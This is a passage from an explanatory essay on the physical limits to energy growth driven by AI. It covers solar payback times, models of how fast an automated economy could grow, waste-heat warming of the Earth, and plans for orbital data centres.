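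Sandberg's figures show how much the assumption of fixed efficiency matters. He estimated that general-purpose computing used about 3.6 exajoules a year and that its capacity grew by 58 per cent a year. Without efficiency gains, computing would have needed 633 exajoules a year within about 11 years, as much energy as the whole world now uses. But efficiency grew by about 56 per cent a year on Koomey's original trend, almost enough to offset the growth in capacity.

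Chips had already fallen behind that trend by 2015, so they were not the only reason electricity use stayed nearly level in the 2010s. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton attributes much of this to companies moving their work from server rooms to large cloud data centres, which kept machines busier and wasted less energy on cooling. He adds that this gain has largely been made already, since AI companies put new chips into efficient buildings from the start.

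The forecast now looks very unlikely. Data centres used about 1.7 exajoules of electricity in 2025. To reach 633 exajoules by 2040, their use would have to grow by 48 per cent a year, but the IEA's central projection is for growth of about 14 per cent a year until 2030.

Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent in 2025, even after efficiency gains. If that growth continued, these sites alone would use as much energy by about 2042 as the whole world does today. The IEA expects their growth to slow to about half that rate.

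## How fast could the energy supply itself grow?

World energy use grows by about 2 per cent a year, while the power used for frontier AI training more than doubles each year. AI companies can take a larger share of the energy supply for a while, but eventually they can use more only if the whole supply grows. How fast it can grow depends on energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. The shorter that time, the sooner the source can help to build the next one.

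### Payback time as a speed limit

Suppose solar farms have an energy payback time of T years, and their owners use all the electricity to build more solar farms. If P is the power supply, then

dP/dt = P/T, so P(t) = P₀ × e^(t/T)

If the payback time is T years, supply grows at a continuous rate of 1/T a year and doubles every 0.69 × T years. It would not grow any faster even if labour, land and raw materials were free. With a payback time of one year, supply multiplies by 2.7 each year and doubles in about eight months.

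The energy return on investment (EROI) of an energy source is its lifetime divided by its payback time, which is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. A solar panel that lasts 25 years and has a payback time of one year has an EROI of 25. A dam that lasted 100 years and had a payback time of four years would have the same EROI, but the number of dams could grow only a quarter as fast.

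| Energy source | Lifetime | Payback time | EROI | Shortest possible doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | 25 years | 1 year | 25 | 8 months |
| Imaginary dam | 100 years | 4 years | 25 | 2.8 years |
| Murphy's example in the energy trap | 40 years | 4 years | 10 | 2.8 years |
| Short-lived solar film (described below) | 1 year | 10 days | 35 | 7 days |

The equation does not include the amount of fuel or sunlight. That amount affects how long growth can last, but a planet with ten times as much desert could not multiply its solar farms any faster.

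People want most of their energy for things other than making solar panels. If they put a tenth of solar output into making new panels, and each panel took a year to generate the energy used to make it and lasted 25 years, supply would grow by about 9 per cent a year and double in just under eight years.

### How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

Building a solar farm takes more than energy. In a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculated how fast a whole economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and added data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast that equipment wears out.

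From these he worked out the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. The calculation solves

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x is the list of every industry's output. A gives the materials that each dollar of output uses up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K the equipment and buildings needed to produce a dollar of output a year. The growth rate g is the one at which all industries can expand together with nothing left over. With a single industry the arithmetic is easy. If a dollar of output takes 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of repairs, 40 cents remain for expansion. If it also takes a dollar's worth of equipment, g is 0.4 a year and the economy doubles in 21 months.

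Binder assumed that a robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, and that one server with eight AI chips can do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. The second figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, but making both robots and computing ten times as expensive only cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46. The table shows his results for factories that run day and night, except for normal maintenance.

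| What the calculation includes | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel extraction that need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Time to build and deliver equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of construction, machinery and metals. Today's economy would first have to shift toward those industries. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation and another two to double again.

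Energy affects Binder's maximum growth rate most when he changes its source. In a later calculation, he also removed offices and other things that companies buy only because they employ people. The maximum growth rate was 1.15 a year with today's energy sources. It fell to 0.48, a doubling time of 17 months, when he modelled electrified industry powered by present-day solar farms. He also calculated a payback time for each industry, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough output to replace itself, including what its suppliers use.

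| Industry | Payback time with present energy | Payback time with electrified industry and solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

The economy can't grow faster than 1 divided by the longest payback time in the table. For solar electricity, that limit is 1/1.6, or about 0.64 a year. Power stations that burn fuel have a much shorter payback time by this measure because most of the energy they use comes later, as fuel, rather than during construction.

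A solar grid also needs storage. In a calculation that keeps the offices, the growth rate for solar with four hours of batteries is 0.45, compared with 0.50 for nuclear power. Four hours of storage would not last through a winter night, so a reliable solar grid would grow even more slowly.

An automated economy could grow faster on fossil fuels at first, but Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, though burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. He therefore thinks an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. This is the only place where his results support the argument from finite energy, because depletion does slow growth, though the slower rate is still more than ten times today's.

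It is also slower than the current growth of AI's power use. The power used for frontier training runs grows 2.2-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.79. A fully automated economy could only just match that rate if it ran its factories day and night on present energy sources and people consumed nothing, and it could not match it on solar power. So even in Binder's scenario, growth in the power used for training would have to slow once training made up a large share of the total.

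### Solar power that pays back in ten days

Binder designed his minimal solar power system, whose materials he compared with world reserves, to find out how short the payback time could become. Most of the material in today's panels is there to make them last for decades outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build the next ones, and a one-year lifespan would be more than enough for that.

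The resulting solar panel resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over crops. It weighs 100 grams per square metre, about a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel, and steel staples hold it to the ground. Its two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light very strongly, are each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. At 25 per cent efficiency in a sunny place, a square metre averages 40 watts over day and night.

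Building a solar power system with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines takes about 0.90 megajoules for each watt it delivers on average. A watt is one joule per second, so the system takes 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days, to produce as much energy as it took to build. Most of that energy goes into the cables, converters and power lines, which take 0.57 megajoules, while the batteries take 0.17 and the panel 0.15.

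A payback time of 10.4 days would allow supply to double every week if factories cost nothing. Factories take energy to build too, and normally they spread that cost over decades of production. In a rapidly growing economy most factories are new and have produced little, so each panel has to carry a larger share. By Binder's estimate this adds 154 × g days to the payback time, where g is the growth rate per day. The growth rate then has to satisfy

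g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

which gives g = 0.054 a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Materials also spend time in smelters and furnaces, and a new aluminium smelter has to warm up slowly or its lining cracks. These delays raise the doubling time to 16 days.

| Design | Payback time | Doubling time from payback alone | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 1.2 days | 9 days |
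| Used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km of lines, no storage | 12.3 days | 9 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km of lines, with storage | 10.4 days | 7 days | 16 days |

Transport between factories would slow growth further, but even with a twelve-day wait at every step, the doubling times would stay between about ten days and a month. The calculation is fairly robust because it depends on many materials rather than on one breakthrough. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, the last design would still double in 32 days.

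Better technology could not shorten the payback time indefinitely. Chemistry sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium works use only about twice that minimum. If every process in the system reached its minimum, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4 days.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that robots building more robots could make physical production grow extremely fast. They call their work a rough research note. It describes three stages, and energy plays a different part in each.

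In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and moving office workers to manual jobs would double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. They make no separate estimate for energy. If energy use rose by 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in output, as it does between countries, a tenfold gain in output would take five times as much energy. Advice through a phone does not shorten the payback time of a solar panel, so this stage could easily run short of power.

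Robots replace human workers in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. The first estimate is based on American factories, which produce about half the value of their own equipment each year, and the second on how soon a robot could earn back its cost. Neither calculation includes building power stations. Davidson and Hadshar instead treat energy as the final limit. Five per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each, roughly the power a human body uses.

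This is reasonable for the robots themselves. The world has made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, which at 100 watts each would draw less than 10 megawatts. Their number could double about 20 times before they used as much energy as the world does now. But the mines, smelters and factories needed to make them would use far more energy, and would need it much earlier. Binder's calculation includes these, so it is the better guide to this stage. It also gives a doubling time of about a year with present energy sources, so the two estimates agree until the economy has to switch to solar power.

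The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that these machines might double their numbers in days or weeks, since fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison leaves out the energy supply, because a fruit fly eats sugar that a plant made and doesn't have to grow the plant. Binder, whose figures partly account for the energy supply, thinks that even nanotechnology would take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, though machines that used power where they collected it might double in several days.

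Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in the number of robots to speed up. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, so they assume that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. In their middle case, continuing this trend until robots used 5 per cent of sunlight gives a doubling time of a few hours. Solar power could not grow that fast because of the energy needed to build it. Binder gets a doubling time of about a day even when assuming that every material takes only the minimum energy chemistry requires, that no storage or power lines are needed, and that building the factories takes no energy.

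### How fast has solar power grown?

Solar power has grown faster than any other large energy source. The world installed a record 664 GW in 2025, and total capacity passed 3 TW early in 2026, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. Capacity had tripled in four years, doubling about every two and a half years. PV Tech's *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025* reports that solar also met 27 per cent of the growth in the world's energy demand that year, more than any other source. Both articles use figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe. The International Renewable Energy Agency's count is lower, at 2,393 GW at the end of 2025 (Kizhakedath, 2026, *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*).

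Falling prices drove much of this. Jardine (2025) puts the price of panels at more than $100 per watt in 1975, $1 in 2012 and about 10 cents in 2025. The renewable energy agency found that the full cost of building a large solar farm fell by 88 per cent between 2010 and 2025, while capacity grew from about 40 GW to 2,393 GW, or nearly six doublings. That gives a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total production doubles, of about 30 per cent. Payback times fell too, partly because manufacturers used thinner silicon and wasted less of it.

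Few build-outs of any kind have been faster.

| Build-out | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| American aircraft production, 1939–44 | 6,000 to 96,000 a year | 15 months |
| World solar capacity, 2022–26 | 1 to 3 TW | 2.5 years |
| French nuclear power, 1973–90 | 15 to 300 TWh a year | 4 years |
| China's electricity generation, 2000–10 | 1,350 to 4,200 TWh a year | 6 years |

Aircraft production grew as fast as Binder's automated economy, but it started from a small base, and the United States diverted workers and factories from almost everything else. China's growth is the most relevant to total energy supply because it covers a whole country's electricity, and it was more than ten times slower than a doubling every few months.

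Annual solar installations grew by 85 per cent in 2023, but by only 32 per cent the year after and 12 per cent in 2025. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF has lowered its forecast three times this year and now expects installations to fall to 556 GW in 2026. The firm expects China to install 243 GW, 37 per cent less than in 2025, because developers there now have to compete in auctions instead of receiving a fixed price. Even so, 556 GW would increase the world's solar capacity by almost a fifth in one year.

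GlobalData, an analytics firm, blames the expected fall in new solar installations in 2026 on policy in a few large markets, not on weakness in solar power itself, according to pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026). Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reports that the firm expects growth to resume in 2027. But policy in those markets is only part of the explanation. In Solarserver's *Globaler Photovoltaik-Ausbau im Jahr 2025 bei 664 Gigawatt* (2026), the head of SolarPower Europe says crowded grids, limits on how much power solar farms may feed in, and negative prices are obstacles in a growing number of countries. These problems get worse as solar power grows, because panels in the same region produce most at the same time of day. SolarPower Europe expects total capacity to reach 6.6 TW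 by the end of 2030, which would mean growing about 17 per cent a year and taking more than four years to double.

The energy needed to make panels explains little of the slowdown. At the average output of existing panels, the 664 GW installed in 2025 will generate about 700 TWh a year, more than all data centres used that year. A panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so making these panels took a similar amount, roughly a quarter of what solar power produced in 2025. Manufacturers could have used much more energy to make panels if enough people had wanted to buy them.

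### Why real growth would be slower

Binder's ten-day payback depends on equipment that nobody has built. Perovskite cells of the kind he describes have reached 28 per cent efficiency in laboratories, but moisture and sunlight damage them, and a thin plastic film would have to protect them for a year. The catalyst his batteries need has worked for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 in a year. If the film failed after two months, the system could still grow, because two months is several times the payback time. But silicon panels are the only proven alternative for now, and they would bring the limit back to about a year. The doubling times of one to two years for an automated economy don't depend on perovskites.

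Binder accepts that complex machinery is a more serious problem. Panels, wires and batteries are simple compared with robots, vehicles and chips, whose parts come from thousands of suppliers. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a new chip factory takes years to reach full output. Input-output tables can hide such bottlenecks because they average the most advanced chip factories with much simpler ones. Binder expects other industries to make up for these delays by expanding earlier, but he considers this harder to estimate than energy.

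Permits could cause even longer delays. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that AI removes all regulatory time and that robot crews build as fast as the best projects today. It also contains a simple model that shows how much depends on this. Suppose that equipment starts to work only L years after people pay for it. If growth without delays would be k, the actual rate g satisfies

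g = k × e^(−gL)

because by the time the equipment works, the economy that paid for it has grown. Solving this for two payback times gives:

| Delay before new capacity works | Doubling time with a 1-year payback | Doubling time with a 10.4-day payback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 7 days |
| 6 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| 2 years | 20 months | 5 months |
| 5 years | 31 months | 11 months |

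The better panels make growth 35 times faster with no delay, but less than three times faster with a five-year delay, a common wait for a grid connection today. With a delay that long, faster permitting would speed up growth more than better solar cells would. Binder replies that if one state or country held up construction, the factories would move to another and make it rich. That may be true of factories, but power lines have to cross the land between the solar farm and its customers, and the people who live there can object.

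At 40 watts per square metre, solar power would need about 450,000 square kilometres, the area of Sweden, to supply all the energy the world now uses. Present solar farms need several times more land because they have gaps between rows and are less efficient. Covering all the land on Earth at 40 watts per square metre would supply about 330 times the world's current energy use, or a little over eight doublings. At 16 days each, those would take less than five months. Growth at that rate could therefore be only brief, and no government would allow it to continue until all the land was covered.

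Economists object that the slowest tasks limit production. Jones and Tonetti's work on automation and growth treats tasks as complements, so very fast progress on some adds little while others stay slow. Binder answers that people freed from automated tasks can do the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then AI would probably be able to do that task too. This works if former accountants, for example, can learn the remaining task in a reasonable time, but it works less well for tasks that extra workers can't speed up much, such as approving a power line or testing whether a new material lasts ten years.

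Even if this growth were possible, people would have to want it. The person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the von Neumann rate assumes that people reinvest everything, and today they consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder thinks competition between countries and companies would push them to reinvest much more. He also estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is a little over three doublings, or about seven years at one doubling every two years. After that, continued growth would depend on rivalry between states, or on uses for energy that hardly exist today.

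## When would continued growth reach the limits of the Earth and the Sun?

If solar panels could generate within days as much energy as it took to make them, the energy supply could grow until the size of the planet limited it. Heat might become a problem before a lack of space for panels did. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. If energy use kept growing, the planet would have to get hotter, however much fuel was left.

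In the 1960s, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko concluded that at the growth rate of the time, heat from human energy use would rival the heat from the Sun in less than 200 years (quoted in Balbi and Lingam, *Waste Heat and Habitability*, 2024).

### Murphy's heat calculation

Tom Murphy, the physicist who described the energy trap, made the best-known version of this argument in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math. American energy use had grown by 2.9 per cent a year since 1650, but he used 2.3 per cent to simplify the arithmetic, because energy use then grows tenfold every century.

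He began with solar power. The world used 12 terawatts (TW) at the time, and panels with 20 per cent efficiency on all the world's land would supply about 7,000 TW. At 2.3 per cent annual growth, demand would reach that level in 275 years. Perfectly efficient panels would delay the limit by another 70 years, and covering the oceans as well would add 55 more.

Other energy sources would not extend this by much, because of the heat they release. A square metre facing the Sun at the Earth's distance receives about 1,360 watts. The Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc but has four times that area of surface, so the average is 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, ice and land reflect about 29 per cent, which leaves 240. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. If human energy use adds q watts per square metre,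 the temperature is steady when

240 + q = σT⁴

Without the added heat, T is 255 kelvin, or −18°C. The Earth's surface is about 33 degrees warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 article for Nature Physics, simply adds those 33 degrees:

surface temperature = ((240 + q) / σ)^(1/4) + 33

If energy use grew tenfold a century, its waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, 373 kelvin, in 412 years. This assumes that the greenhouse effect continues to keep the surface 33 kelvin warmer than the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, which would then be 340 kelvin. At that temperature, the Earth would radiate 758 watts per square metre, 518 more than it absorbs from the Sun. Over the Earth's whole surface, the difference comes to about 264,000 TW. The world now uses 633 exajoules a year, or 20 TW, so energy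 use would have to grow about 13,000-fold to supply that much heat.

People would be in trouble much earlier. Near 255 kelvin, each extra degree raises the heat the Earth radiates by 4σT³, or about 3.8 watts per square metre. Warming the Earth by one degree therefore takes about 1,900 TW, less than a hundred times present energy use. The table uses Murphy's equation, and the descriptions of the next three levels come from research that Balbi and Lingam review.

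| Warming from waste heat alone | Added heat | Multiple of today's energy use | Years away at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 1,900 TW | 100 | 200 |
| 6°C (a fast rise might collapse biodiversity) | 12,000 TW | 600 | 280 |
| 12°C (large areas too hot for mammals) | 25,000 TW | 1,200 | 310 |
| 42°C (the Earth starts to lose its water to space) | 100,000 TW | 5,000 | 370 |
| 85°C (water boils) | 264,000 TW | 13,000 | 410 |

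These figures leave out climate feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Climate scientists' central estimates imply that feedbacks multiply warming by about 2.5, so the first degree of warming would come 40 years earlier.

Large errors in the other direction would not change the dates much either. Each threshold would come 30 years later if energy use produced half as much heat, and a century later if it produced a tenth as much. The equation is crude, but it gives sensible results for small changes. When Balbi and Lingam applied a similar equation to a forecast of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100, they got 0.36 to 1.8 degrees of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 in a full climate model.

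In Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, Murphy's account of a dinner conversation, an economist asks whether engineers could send the heat away in some other form. Murphy replies that a laser can beam energy into space, but it needs high-grade energy such as electricity, and waste heat is only slightly warmer than its surroundings. A perfect engine running between 330 and 300 kelvin converts just 9 per cent of its heat input to work.

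A giant sunshade would help more, since each watt of sunlight it blocked would let the Earth release another watt of waste heat without warming. But the Earth radiates only about 122,000 TW at its present temperature. Even if the shade blocked all sunlight, which would kill every plant, energy use growing at 2.3 per cent a year would reach that limit in 380 years.

Waste heat is currently a minor cause of global warming. It averages 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7. In large, dense cities, however, it already contributes noticeably to local warming. Murphy's comparison overstates the global effect. He puts the planet's current energy imbalance at about 1 watt per square metre, ten times the waste heat, but he averages the waste heat over the area of the Earth's disc rather than its whole surface. When both are averaged over the whole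 surface, the imbalance is about 25 times the waste heat.

Murphy doesn't expect any of this to happen. He calls the extrapolation absurd and made it to show that growth in energy use must end, as UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits* explains. He thinks growth in fossil fuel use, which drove most of the historical trend, will probably stop within decades. He also argues that economic growth would have to stop some time after growth in energy use does.

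Economists have begun to include waste heat in their models, with less definite results. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) combines a simple climate model with a model of productivity and finds that waste heat either stops economic growth in a few hundred years or never does, depending on which plausible assumptions are used. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* finds that growth continues only if people address the heat. Neither result shows that energy use on Earth can keep growing exponentially. The heat calculation is about as solid as any argument in this debate, but it puts the limit centuries away, so it doesn't support the claim that growth will end within decades.

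### Why sunlight adds less heat

Fossil fuels, fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground or in atomic nuclei, so all of it adds heat to the Earth. Sunlight that falls on dark ground turns into heat anyway. If a solar panel converts some of it into electricity, that energy still becomes heat later, in a computer or a kettle.

A panel adds heat only if it is darker than the ground it covers, because it then absorbs light that would have gone back into space. If the ground reflects a fraction a of the sunlight, the panel reflects b and turns a fraction η into electricity, then

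extra heat per unit of electricity = (a − b) / η

Perfect black panels that replace surfaces with an average reflection of 30 per cent add at most 0.3 units of heat per unit of electricity. Balbi and Lingam use this case, but they note that real panels waste most of the light they absorb and so must cover more ground to produce the same electricity. A panel that reflects 10 per cent of sunlight and is 25 per cent efficient adds 0.2 units of heat on dark ground that reflects 15 per cent, but a full unit in a bright desert that reflects 35 per cent. Even that is much less than the roughly three units from a nuclear power station, including the heat released when people use the electricity.

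Solar power therefore postpones the heat problem, but only while energy use stays within the sunlight that the Earth receives. If perfectly black panels covered the whole planet, they would absorb all 340 watts per square metre, and Murphy's equation gives a warming of 23 degrees. Bringing in more sunlight with mirrors in space, or beaming down power from panels in orbit, would add heat just as a reactor does.

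### What would 15 per cent growth change?

Nachtrieb and Smith argue that AI brings these limits much closer. Robert Nachtrieb is at MIT, and Steven Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which has plans for data centres in orbit. If energy use starts at D and grows at a rate r, it reaches a limit L after

t = k / r, where k = ln(L / D)

At a constant growth rate, the time to reach a limit rises only with the logarithm of that limit. The Sun gives off about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, but k, the natural logarithm of the limit divided by current energy use, rises only from 9.1 to 30.6. Energy use would match the Sun's whole output after about 3,000 years at 1 per cent growth, or about 200 years at 15 per cent.

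The values of k in the table are for 15 per cent growth. The last column repeats the calculation for data centres alone, which used 1.75 exajoules of electricity in 2025.

| Limit | k | Years at 2.3%, all energy use | Years at 15%, all energy use | Years at 15%, data centres alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9.1 | 390 | 60 | 100 |
| Heat that boils the Earth's surface | 10.0 | 430 | 67 | 106 |
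| All heavy hydrogen in the oceans, used for fusion | 22.0 | 880 | 147 | 186 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 1,330 | 204 | 243 |

The claim that the Earth could boil within a lifetime depends on wrongly applying 15 per cent annual growth to all the world's energy use. Data centres' energy use has been growing at roughly that rate, but it is only a quarter of one per cent of the world's total. Energy use by cars, heating and steelworks is growing far more slowly. If data centres' energy use kept growing by 15 per cent a year, it would take 39 years to match the world's current total, which is why the dates in the last column are about 40 years later.

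Nachtrieb and Smith avoid this mistake in a simulation later in the paper, where only AI's energy use grows by 15 per cent and all other energy use grows by 2 per cent. In it, solar panels cover the Earth's surface in about 2100 and the oceans' heavy hydrogen runs out in about 2200, close to the dates in the last column.

A smaller problem makes the boiling estimate too late. The formula starts from 255 kelvin, the temperature Earth would have without greenhouse gases. Starting from the actual surface temperature of 288 kelvin lowers k from 10.0 to 9.3 and brings boiling forward from 67 years to 62. By the same formula, data centres alone would boil the surface after about 101 years.

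If data centres ran on nuclear power and their energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, they would warm the Earth by one degree after about 70 years. About 30 more years of growth would increase their energy use another hundredfold and bring the Earth to boiling point. People would stop building reactors before then because crops would be dying, so growth at this rate could not last a hundred years.

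The table also shows that fuel would not be the limit. At present energy use, the oceans hold enough heavy hydrogen for 25 billion years of fusion. Even at 15 per cent growth, people would make the Earth uninhabitable long before they used up this fuel.

### Computing in orbit

Murphy's calculation assumes that people use the energy on Earth. Computing is easier to move off Earth than most industries because its product is information. An orbiting steelworks would have to ship its steel down to customers, but an orbiting data centre could send its results by laser or radio and radiate its heat into space.

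Sunlight is also more plentiful there. A satellite can orbit along the boundary between day and night and stay in sunlight almost all the time, with no clouds or atmosphere in the way. Google estimates that a panel in such an orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground, according to BestMediaInfo's *Google outlines ‘Project Suncatcher’, a space-based AI data centre plan*.

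Cooling is harder than the low temperature of space suggests. On Earth, air and water carry heat away from chips. In a vacuum, a satellite can only radiate it, as Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, point out. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the size of radiator it needs. A flat panel that radiates a power P from both sides at temperature T must have an area of at least

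A = P / (2σT⁴)

At 20°C, one megawatt of computing needs about 1,200 square metres of radiator. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, gives almost the same figure, 13,000 square feet. At 60°C, 720 square metres would be enough, because radiation increases steeply with temperature. A gigawatt would need 0.7 square kilometres of radiator at 60°C and about 3 square kilometres of solar panels at 25 per cent efficiency. Radiators are therefore a large part of the design, though smaller than the panels.

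SpaceX has chosen a compact design. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes satellites that each have 110 square metres of double-sided radiator, turned edge-on to the Sun, and up to 250 kilowatts of power. The average computing load is 175 kilowatts, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026). At that load, even perfect radiators of this size would have to run at 71°C. At peak power they would reach 103°C, which is too hot for most chips unless the peaks are short or a heat pump carries the heat to the radiators.

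Launch cost decides whether any of this makes economic sense. Google thinks orbital computing could become feasible around 2035 if launches fall to about $200 per kilogram, compared with $1,500 to $2,900 now, Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space* reports. SpaceX's prospectus assumes satellites that carry more than 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, or at most 10 kilograms for each kilowatt. If a satellite lasts five years, launching it would then cost:

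| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt | Cost per kilowatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2,000 | $400 |
| $1,500 | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| $2,900 | $29,000 | $5,800 |

On the ground, electricity for a kilowatt of computing costs about $530 a year from a cheap grid and $1,750 from on-site gas turbines. Orbit would therefore be competitive on this measure at a launch price of $200 per kilogram, but it is far too expensive at today's launch prices. The assumed 100 kilowatts per tonne is also very optimistic. A 175-kilowatt satellite would weigh 1.75 tonnes at that ratio, while a ground-based rack of 72 Nvidia chips, about what each satellite would carry, has weighed roughly 1.4 tonnes by itself.

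Free electricity from sunlight would cut the total cost for an AI company by only 6 to 16 per cent, because chips cost much more than the electricity to run them. In the near term, the attraction is avoiding queues for grid connections and opposition from voters who don't want a data centre nearby.

### SpaceX and Google in late 2026

SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, which it described as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to a public notice from the American communications regulator (FCC, 2026). The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by energy use in 1964, and a level II civilization uses the whole output of a star. A million satellites averaging 175 kilowatts each would use 175 gigawatts, which is about three times the average power of all the world's data centres in 2025 but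 about one part in two thousand trillion of the Sun's output.

The FCC approved the project, called Starmind, on 25 November. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite business, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the regulator to refuse. Their objections included the risk of collisions and of satellites failing to leave orbit safely. SpaceX must have its first satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). Its Starlink network has about 11,000 satellites.

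The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre satellites* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has promised a first launch in the last quarter of 2027 and many more in 2028. The company eventually wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, but it warned investors in its prospectus that the technologies were unproven or did not yet exist and that the business might never be commercially viable.

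Live Trading News calculates that launching a million satellites would take about 17,500 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket, each carrying 100 tonnes. If the satellites lasted five years, SpaceX would need 3,500 flights a year to replace them, or nearly ten a day. The latest version of Starship first reached orbit in September 2026. SpaceX caught the upper stage on its return from a flight in November but lost the booster, and it has not yet flown a full load or reused the rocket quickly.

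Google is further along in testing but has much smaller plans. On 1 October 2026 it launched a prototype satellite with four of its own AI chips and about one kilowatt of solar power. The satellite soon ran one of Google's AI models and sent back a haiku, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). It can power only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes. Google plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027 and has designed clusters of 81 satellites that would fly 100 to 200 metres apart, so that fast laser links could join their chips into one machine.

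Radiation is another problem for these chips because a charged particle can flip a bit without any sign of an error. Google's ground tests suggested that this would hardly affect a model answering questions but could disrupt training. Google's researchers also estimate that SpaceX would have to fly Starship 1,800 times before costs fell as they did for its earlier rockets.

Even if SpaceX built all of Starmind, it would not postpone the limits for long. If data centres kept growing at 14 per cent a year, the rate the IEA projects to 2030, their average power use would rise from 55 gigawatts in 2025 to 230 gigawatts in 11 years. That is as much as the whole constellation and everything running on the ground in 2025 would use together. Low orbits also have limited room. A complete shell of panels 1,000 kilometres above the ground would intercept only a third more sunlight than the Earth does,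 and it would leave the Earth in the dark. Growing much further would require collectors in orbit around the Sun.

### Capturing the Sun's output

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilization might surround its star with collectors. A solid shell would be unstable, so engineers who take the idea seriously imagine a swarm of separate satellites. In his 2011 post for Do the Math, Murphy calculated that a shell 4 millimetres thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take as much material as the Earth contains.

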